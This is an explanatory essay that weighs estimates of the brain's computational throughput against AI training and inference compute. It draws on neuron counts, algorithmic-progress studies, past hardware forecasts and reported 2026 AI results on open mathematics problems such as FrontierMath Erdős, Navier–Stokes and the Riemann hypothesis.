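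Sex differences also suggest that something besides volume matters. Men's brains are on average about 1.4 standard deviations larger than women's. If the relation Cox and colleagues measured applied across the sexes, men would score about six IQ points higher, but studies find little or no difference in average intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* attributes this to other features of the brain's structure and connections that make up for the difference in size.

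These studies can't hold throughput constant, because two brains of equal volume may have different numbers of synapses and different firing rates. The Biobank's participants were also middle-aged or older, and those who came for scans tended to live in less deprived areas than other participants. As a measure of ability, a short reasoning test is a poor substitute for years of scientific work.

### Elephants and whales

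Wolfram suggests that larger brains pass thresholds of ability, as artificial networks seem to have done. He says a human's 100 billion neurons are enough for language with grammar, while a cat's 100 million or so seem not to be. His figure for cats is probably too low, since a count published in 2017 found about 250 million neurons in the cat's cortex alone, but the human brain still has far more.

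Elephants are a problem for any threshold based on total neuron count. In 2014 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 257 billion neurons in the brain of one African elephant, three times the human average of 86 billion by the same method. About 98 percent of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, and its cortex had only 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in a human's.

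Humans have more neurons in the cortex than elephants do, but perhaps not more than whales. In 2014, Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the largest part of the cortex. That is nearly twice the human count obtained by a similar method. An earlier study found about 13 billion in the minke whale, a heavier animal, so either whale species differ greatly or the counts are unreliable.

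A neuron count doesn't measure operations per second either. Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny cells with about four inputs each, so an elephant's extra cerebellar neurons may add little to its total operations per second. Byrnes thinks the cerebellum exists largely to make up for how slowly neurons pass signals. If so, a faster machine would not need much of the cerebellum's activity.

These comparisons also cannot separate the effects of the brain from those of the body and the way an animal lives. A whale has no hands, cannot make a fire, and leaves no written records. Nobody knows what pilot whales could do if they had hands and access to written knowledge. The counts show that having many neurons is not enough for human achievements, and having many cortical neurons probably isn't either, but they don't show what else is needed.

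### Fifty thousand years with similar brains

People 50,000 years ago had brains at least as large as ours. They made stone tools but had no writing, no arithmetic beyond simple counting, and no science. If a brain's operations per second depend on its synapses and energy supply, theirs must have been about the same as ours.

The obvious explanation is culture, the knowledge and methods that people learn from one another and pass on. Logarithms are an example. Multiplying two seven-digit numbers by hand takes 49 single-digit multiplications and a long addition. With a table of logarithms, a person looks up the logarithm of each number, adds the two logarithms, and finds the number whose logarithm is the sum. Kepler used logarithms to prepare the planetary tables he published in 1627. His brain was no faster than when he had struggled with the orbit of Mars, but he could now do the same calculation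 in far fewer steps.

Unless the abilities needed for reading and algebra evolved separately on several continents, people had them long before anyone invented either. The ancestors of Aboriginal Australians settled their continent about 50,000 years ago and had little contact with most other peoples until recent centuries, yet their descendants learn to read and do algebra at school, as children elsewhere do. Genes may still have changed, since evolution has continued over those 50,000 years, and fossil skulls suggest that the brain's shape was still changing around the start of that period.

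Jakob Pietschnig, who led the 2022 study of brain volume, and Martin Voracek found in 2015 that average IQ scores had risen by nearly three points a decade since 1909, which is too fast for genetic change to explain. If each 10 percent increase in brain volume added four points, brains would have had to grow by roughly 70 percent to produce that rise. Psychologists disagree about how much of the rise reflects better thinking and how much reflects schooling, better health or familiarity with tests. None of these explanations requires a large increase in the brain's throughput.

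### Chess in a very small machine

Learning a better method changes what a brain can do, just as a better program changes what a computer can do. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Paul Christiano gave chess as an example. He said that playing chess far better than any human takes a computation much smaller than an insect's brain, although people once thought the game drew on all of a player's intelligence.

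Byrnes checked this by comparing a honey bee, which has about a million neurons and a billion synapses, with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games. He guessed from figures people had posted online that AlphaZero's network had fewer than 50 million parameters, which is less than a twentieth of the bee's number of synapses.

That comparison concerns storage, and the result is different for operations. AlphaZero's network applies most of its parameters to each of the board's 64 squares, with one multiplication and one addition each time. For 50 million parameters, that is about 6×10^9 FLOP per position. AlphaZero examined some 60,000 positions a second in its matches, which would take about 4×10^14 FLOP/s. By Carlsmith's method, a bee's billion synapses need only 10^8 to 10^11 FLOP/s. AlphaZero therefore used thousands of times more operations per second than a bee, and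 almost as many as the common figure for a human.

Christiano's claim holds up better for programs that rely less on large networks. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4 played a chess tournament in Buenos Aires on a mobile phone. It won nine games and drew one, a performance equivalent to a rating of 2,898, higher than any human had held. The phone's processor ran at about 5×10^8 clock ticks per second, which is within the bee's range if one tick does roughly the work of one FLOP. The program examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with about 200 million for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

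A grandmaster's brain performs 10^15 operations per second, about two million times as many as that phone, but the grandmaster would probably lose to it at chess. Most of the brain's activity has nothing to do with chess, and the part that does evolved for other purposes.

Christiano thought that science clearly makes better use of a brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. He found it conceivable that a mind no more sophisticated than a crow's would outdo people at science and engineering if it were designed for them. Chess is weak evidence for this because the rules never change and the players always know who has won. A scientist often has to decide what the problem is, which no chess program has to do.

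### How quickly programs improve

Researchers measure this kind of improvement as algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to get a fixed result. An example comes from linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of limits. The mathematician Martin Grötschel estimated that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, a speed-up of 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

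In AI, the fixed result is usually a test score, and researchers measure the training compute needed to reach it. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute after seven years of progress. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to predict text to a given accuracy had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

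In December 2025, Ho and a different group of colleagues put the results of many tests on a single scale and estimated that progress was faster than earlier work had found, though the results were broadly consistent. The same month, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued that the computation needed to match an earlier model's abilities might be falling 60-fold each year.

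| Estimate | Fixed result | Yearly fall in computation | Time for a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Accuracy at classifying images | 1.7 times | About 4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Accuracy at predicting text | 2.8 times | About 2 years |
| Scher, 2025 | Scores on tests of ability | Perhaps 60 times | About 7 months |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. For example, a company can cheaply train a small model to score well by using answers written by a large one, but only because someone has already paid to train the large one. Companies can also choose training data that resembles the tests, which raises scores more than general ability. Scher's figure for catching up is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it becomes cheaper to reach a level no model has reached before.

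Some progress comes from removing components. Byrnes points out that language programs used attention, a technique that lets a network weigh the relevance of different words, before the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. They combined it with other components, many of which turned out to be unnecessary. The paper's design, the transformer, left those out and is the basis of most language models today.

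A newer model can also outperform its predecessor with less training compute. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but the research group Epoch AI concluded that it had probably used less training compute. This is an estimate, because OpenAI does not publish the totals. GPT-4.5 relied mainly on a very large amount of training in text prediction. For GPT-5, OpenAI seems to have started from a smaller model and put more effort into later training, in which the model practises solving problems. GPT-5 can also use more computation to work through a hard question before it answers, which training compute does not include.

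### Raising an engineer and training a model

A 20-year-old engineer has had 20 years of upbringing and education. Byrnes reasons that if the brain runs at a constant rate, producing the engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. At the common figure for the brain's operations per second, those 20 years come to only about twice the computation used to train GPT-3, which could not do an engineer's job.

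The corresponding ratio for AI may be far higher. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That ratio would be at least ten million times the engineer's.

Karnofsky's figure describes a future system, and the ratio depends heavily on a model's size. A language model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter to process a token and about 6 to learn from one. The ratio of training compute to a year's use is therefore three times the number of training tokens divided by the number of tokens processed in a year. At ten tokens a second, a model would process about 3×10^8 tokens in a year. GPT-3 trained on about 3×10^11 tokens, so its ratio is only about 3,000.

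Larger models need more training data. In 2022 DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 models of different sizes and found that the best use of a fixed amount of training compute was about 20 tokens per parameter. At that rate, a model with 10^14 parameters, one for each synapse in a brain, would need 2×10^15 tokens. A person taking in ten tokens a second would need six million years to get through them.

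This is close to an explanation that Byrnes credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, among others. On this view, a brain of our size would ideally learn for millions of years, but early humans died of other causes long before that, so evolution produced large brains with very little training. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it is the main reason. He thinks the brain's real memory capacity is too small for the argument to work, and that learning in the cortex differs too much from training a transformer for the same rule to apply to both. People's skills also tend to plateau, whereas a badly undertrained learner should keep improving, although ageing makes this evidence hard to interpret.

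Another explanation is that evolution did much of the training in advance. Over millions of generations, it may have shaped the brain into an unusually good learner, which would leave a child with less to learn. Byrnes mostly rejects this too. He accepts that the brain has some finely tuned features, but thinks a small team of programmers could find equivalents by trial and error. He has no firm explanation of his own beyond the fact that brains and language models learn differently.

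Culture alone probably cannot explain the gap. Children learn from books and teachers, so they don't have to rediscover what earlier generations worked out, but language models train on many of the same books.

The engineer's first 20 years also differ from a model's training, though the comparison treats them as equivalent. Wolfram notes that brains mix learning with thinking, while current language models do most of their learning before they are used. The engineer spent much of those 20 years seeing, walking and playing, which had little to do with engineering. A company can also train a model once and then copy it, whereas every new engineer needs another 20 years.

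### Better programs or faster machines

AI researchers have long disagreed about whether they mainly lack programs or computing power. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote in a Q&A about the field, last revised in 2007, that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He gave no calculation to support this opinion.

Similarly, Eliezer Yudkowsky said in a discussion Byrnes quotes that he would not be surprised if people could eventually find a way to run general intelligence on a home computer from 1995. He did not know whether getting close would take a hundred years or a thousand.

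There must be some minimum throughput. A critic of Yudkowsky's claim about the even older 286 chip pointed out that a program has to do at least a few operations on every pixel of a video to see. A modest 640 by 480 video at 30 frames per second has about nine million pixels per second, and a typical 286 ran at around ten million ticks per second. That is about one tick per pixel, which is hardly enough to process the video and leaves nothing for reasoning about it. But this minimum applies to vision, and a mathematician who worked only with text would not need to meet it.

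Moravec thought that computing power determined how fast AI advanced. He argued in 1998 that AI programs had run at about 1 MIPS from the 1960s until 1990, because researchers used improvements in hardware to get cheaper machines and more of them instead of faster ones. Each program's available speed then rose to hundreds of MIPS within a decade, and methods that had long seemed hopeless began to work. This history fits his view but does not prove it, since programmers also had thirty more years to improve their methods.

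Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a related argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs for chess, Go, speech and vision, and each time lost to general methods that could use more computation. He considered search and learning the most important of these methods. Programs still matter in Sutton's argument, which is about which ones win as computers get faster.

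McCarthy could be right that a finished program needs little computing power, even if Moravec and Sutton are right that finding one takes a lot. Michael Hippke estimated in 2020 that Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, would play at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994, three years before IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him. But Stockfish's programmers had improved it by running hundreds of millions of test games on volunteers' computers, which took hundreds of years of processor time. The same tests would have taken tens of thousands of years of processor time on 1994 machines, which were hundreds of times slower.

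Some programs outperform others only on large machines. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of training, so a researcher with a small computer might have seen little reason to prefer it.

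Computers can also search for better programs directly. The standard method of multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, and a method from 1969 takes 49. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and test changes to programs, found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models, shortening their training by about 1 percent.

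## What computers have done since they passed the estimates

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the brain's operations per second to predict when machines would match people. Many of their dates have now passed.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated the brain's capacity at 10^13 operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that rate before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Ten years later he raised the estimate to 10^14 and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. He thought robots would improve along with the hardware, from roughly a lizard's abilities around 2010 to a person's around 2040. Carlsmith points out that Moravec knew machines would also need the right software but considered computing power "the pacing factor for AI".

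In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil settled on 10^16 calculations per second as his estimate of the brain's capacity. He expected a supercomputer to reach that rate by 2010 and a 1,000-dollar computer to reach it by about 2020. He thought matching human intelligence would take more than speed, and he expected brain scans to give researchers a working model of it by the mid-2020s. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

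### When the hardware arrived

Moravec's hardware forecasts were cautious. In 2003, Virginia Tech built a supercomputer out of 1,100 Apple computers for about 5 million dollars, and it passed 10^13 FLOP/s. A 699-dollar graphics card, the GTX 1080 Ti, reached the same rate in 2017, thirteen years before his date for personal computers. Kurzweil was nearly right about supercomputers, since Japan's K computer passed 10^16 FLOP/s in November 2011. He was too optimistic about cheap machines, since a 699-dollar RTX 3080 performed about 3×10^13 FLOP/s in 2020, roughly 1/300 of the 10^16 he had forecast.

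These comparisons depend on precision, the number of bits a computer uses for each number. A 64-bit number has about 16 significant decimal digits, a 32-bit number about 7, and an 8-bit number one or two. Numbers with fewer bits take less circuitry to multiply, so a chip can process more of them each second. Many scientific simulations need 64 bits, while neural networks usually work well enough with 16 or 8. The RTX 4090 performs 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia advertised 1.3×10^15 for the same card by counting 8-bit operations and assuming that half of a network's parameters are zeros, which the chip can skip.

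The next table shows when machines passed 10^15 FLOP/s, the common figure for the brain. The speeds don't include operations skipped because an input is zero, and the table leaves out Cerebras's processors, each of which takes up a whole silicon wafer.

| Date | Machine | FLOP/s | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos | 1.03×10^15, measured | 64-bit |
| 2022 | Nvidia H100, a single processor | 2×10^15, rated maximum | 8-bit |
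| 2023 | AMD MI300X, a single processor | 1.3×10^15, rated maximum | 16-bit |

Two years before Roadrunner, the Japanese institute RIKEN announced a machine with a rated speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, but it could do little except simulate molecules. An H100 performs only about 7×10^13 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, the standard used for Roadrunner, so by that measure it is still far short of 10^15. But low precision may be a fairer standard for comparison with a brain, because a synapse with 26 distinguishable strengths stores fewer than 5 bits.

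### What AI could do by then

AI in 2008 was far below human ability. That August, the Go program MoGo beat a professional player while running on 800 processor cores of a Dutch supercomputer, but only with a head start of nine stones. The same year, the computer scientist Philippe Golle published a program that could tell cats from dogs in photographs about 83 percent of the time. That was accurate enough to be a concern for the operators of websites that used such pictures to keep out automated visitors.

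The date for a single processor is closer to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but this is mostly a coincidence. The abilities of the model behind ChatGPT came from training on large numbers of older processors. No single processor could have done that training in a reasonable time.

Roadrunner had the same problem. Even with the right program and enough memory, it would have needed more than nine years at full speed to do the 3×10^23 FLOP that went into training GPT-3, and about 600 years for GPT-4. It matched the brain's rate when running a program but was far too slow to produce one by machine learning. Carlsmith made this objection to forecasts based on the computation needed to run a program, because training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would otherwise know how to write.

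Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP and training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10^26. The table converts such totals into the time a brain would take to perform as many operations.

| System | Training compute | Time for a brain at 10^15 operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (2015) | 10^19 FLOP | About 3 hours |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3×10^23 FLOP | About 10 years |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2×10^25 FLOP | About 630 years |
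| Grok 4 (2025) | 5×10^26 FLOP | About 16,000 years |

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second means that each of these times could be up to a hundred times longer or shorter, so GPT-4's could be anything from 6 to 63,000 years. At the middle of the range, training runs began to use more operations than a scientist's brain performs in a decade around 2020, but GPT-3 made no notable discoveries. Most of its operations went into learning to predict text, just as most of the scientist's brain activity goes into things other than making discoveries.

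### How far ability followed computation

The systems that came closest to human ability needed enormous amounts of training compute, so Moravec was right that AI would have to wait for faster machines. Kurzweil was wrong that the software would come from brain scans. Scans have not produced a working model of human intelligence, and language models learned mainly from text people wrote.

Kurzweil's predicted date for a machine to pass the Turing test may have been too late. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When they told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil has a bet on a much harder version, with two-hour interviews.

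To measure a model's ability, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released about two and a half years later. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. Training compute alone can't explain the increase, because GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5.

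By May 2026, METR's figure for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR considers its tasks too short to measure anything longer reliably. Ten years of full-time work is about 20,000 hours, which is 1,250 times as long as 16 hours, or a little over ten doublings. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have both put the doubling time at around four months, and at that rate the doublings would take about three and a half years. That is a very long way to extend a trend, and nobody has timed people on a set of ten-year tasks.

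Nor are METR's task lengths a ceiling. During 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had defeated people for far longer than a decade.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The objection to measuring the brain in operations per second assumes that an insight takes far fewer operations than a brain performs in several years. AI systems make this assumption easier to test, because engineers can estimate how many operations a model used and then run it again.

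Epoch AI described the most carefully controlled test so far in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It consists of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that nobody had solved by August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, picked them from 652 open ones. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives his criteria as mathematical interest and difficulty. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of 300 dollars and 72 hours. It must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step.

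OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, in 15 and 16 hours, for 218 and 247 dollars. Four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three more. All the attempts together cost over 220,000 dollars.

More computation solved more problems to some extent, as it should have if throughput were the main limit. The three extra solutions each cost more than 300 dollars, so the official budget would have ruled them out. But Epoch AI made 172 attempts at most of the other problems without solving any, while Astra solved one of its five problems six times out of six, once for only 47 dollars. More computation helped with a few problems at the edge of what the model could do, but the unsolved ones would have required far more computation or a different approach.

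Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows that the number of problems solved had risen to 17 of the 68 by 29 October, nearly two months later. A newer OpenAI model solved many of the 17. Its results are not exactly comparable with Astra's, because OpenAI did not have to stay within Epoch AI's budget or write its proofs in Lean. Writing a proof in Lean can take much more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May, the proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

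### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by this newer model, which it had not named or made public. They contain 372 groups of results, from about 4,000 problems the company had given the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed a full solution for 63 percent of the 372 and a solution to special cases for another 27 percent. Only 42 percent came with a complete proof in Lean.

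A Lean check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but someone still has to confirm that the statement in the code means the same as the original question. Leech and colleagues found that nobody had yet done this for the October results. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a wrong sign, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

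OpenAI had already claimed a bigger result on 8 September, a solution to a long-standing problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a smooth flow can develop an infinite speed. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find a solution, and formalising and checking it took another 17.

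A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code did not match the proof in OpenAI's paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) quotes Hansen as saying that the code probably contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a stronger result, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) notes that their proof depended on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

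### The Riemann hypothesis in six weeks

On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, and mathematicians use it to describe how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof was a Lean program of 17 million lines.

Volunteers checked it within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof are correct. Experts had already examined the statement, which Alpöge took from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the program, two separate tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with a proof that they can't accept a false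 proof.

According to the timeline in HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), serious work on the Riemann hypothesis began on 6 October and the breakthrough came about six weeks later, on 15 November. Mathematicians had expected the problem to last much longer. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had not expected a solution before 2050, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

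A rough human comparison is Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, who released an unfinished proof of the hypothesis on the same day as Alpöge. He had worked on it without AI for almost 12 years. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes his former supervisor, Brian Conrad, who called the draft credible and without major gaps. But Alpöge also had years of training in number theory, and he chose the approach. He says Claude supplied key steps near the end, some of which he did not fully understand.

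A proof that nobody understands may not count as an insight. Tao said mathematicians had learned almost nothing from this one, but that may be changing quickly. On 25 November, Anthropic's Luke Sernau and colleagues used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a 15-step explanation by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, which shows how the argument connects prime numbers with elliptic curves, a different part of number theory. By 1 December, nobody had documented a fundamental error. Still, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

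### How many operations an AI discovery takes

OpenAI said its October results took an average of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive subscription. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between 1 and 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. At Erdil's 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per token, that is 10^17 to 2×10^19 FLOP, which a brain would perform in about two minutes to six hours.

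The model also failed on most of the 4,000 problems, making about eleven attempts for each result. If the failures took as much computation as the successes, the total rises to between 20 minutes and two and a half days of brain activity. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, so the computation per token could be much higher. Even if it were a hundred times higher, the upper figure would be a little over eight months.

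These numbers support the assumption that an insight can take far fewer operations than a brain performs in ten years, but only if we leave out the computation used to train the model. If training took as much computation as Grok 4's did, and we divided all of it among the 372 results, each would take 1.3×10^24 FLOP, or about 43 years of brain activity. That overstates the computation behind each result, since the same model can do many other things, but some of the training should still count. A fair comparison with a mathematician would have to treat the model's training and the mathematician's education in the same way.

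Navier–Stokes may have taken much more computing. Alpöge and Buckmaster, who were working on the problem at the same time, accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) reports that they estimated OpenAI spent about 15 million dollars on computing for the search, and that the company denied the accusations. At the prices Leech and colleagues used, that would buy 1.5×10^22 to 3×10^23 FLOP, or between six months and ten years of brain activity. To do that much computing in 88 hours, OpenAI's computers would have had to run at 50 to 1,000 times the brain's supposed rate. If the allegation about cost is true, high throughput mattered a great deal to this discovery.

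AI's quick results also don't show whether people are slow because they lack throughput or because they have to think in sequence. At 50 tokens a second, a model could write about 170 million tokens, one after another, in the six weeks that Alpöge spent on the Riemann hypothesis. A scientist takes about 50 million deliberate steps in a decade of work. A token may be a smaller step than a thought, but the model has an advantage in both throughput and the number of steps it can take in sequence.

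### What the models took from people

Language models learn from an enormous amount of published research. *Scientific American* found that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions that were already in the literature. A count of the model's operations leaves out those that other people's brains had already performed, just as a count of Einstein's would leave out Riemann's and Grossmann's.

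On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of another Millennium Prize Problem. The proof shows that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. On 10 November, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI said it was satisfied, after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. Its members did not claim to fully understand the written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

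The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, the proof came late because too few people were working on it, and more throughput can shorten that kind of delay. Witten thought the other half of the problem was much further off because nobody has done similar preparatory work for it.

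### Many attempts and chosen problems

A company can make a model look quicker than it is by running thousands of attempts and publishing the best ones. This probably matters less for the October results than for earlier ones. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of them. But Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten.

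The selection of problems is harder to correct for. When OpenAI announced ten results from Astra in August, it admitted that the model had failed on other major problems but did not say how many, as eWeek noted in *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. In October it gave a total of about 4,000 attempts, of which 372, or 9 percent, succeeded. Epoch AI avoids the problem by using a fixed list, on which Astra's official score was only 3 percent. People had already asked the questions on both lists, so neither list tests whether a model would have thought of them. The students who looked for Kepler's third law also had the advantage of being given the question.

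OpenAI and Anthropic also tend to work on the same famous problems. On 23 November, each published a proof of a 1979 conjecture about which mathematical expressions are hard to compute. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes the proofs as independent. Human experts had not finished reviewing either one. The two systems had similar training and reached the same result almost together, as Darwin and Wallace did after reading Malthus.

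### Fields without a proof checker

Mathematics suits these systems unusually well because it requires no experiments and software can reject a wrong answer within hours. A model that can check its own attempts can make thousands of mistakes and keep trying. Einstein had no such check, and for two years he believed a flawed argument that only the draft equations would work. Software might have caught the flaw much sooner if someone had been able to write the argument in Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that these systems' ability to solve such problems does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

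Results from other fields are fewer and less clear. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, much of the discovery happened at the usual speed of laboratory work, and the time Claude spent is a poor measure of how long the discovery took.

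Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on machine learning research, where experiments run on computers and take much less time than in biology. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), they gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and both models are older than the ones behind the autumn's mathematical results. But the agents fell short even though they had fast computers and did not have to wait for a laboratory.
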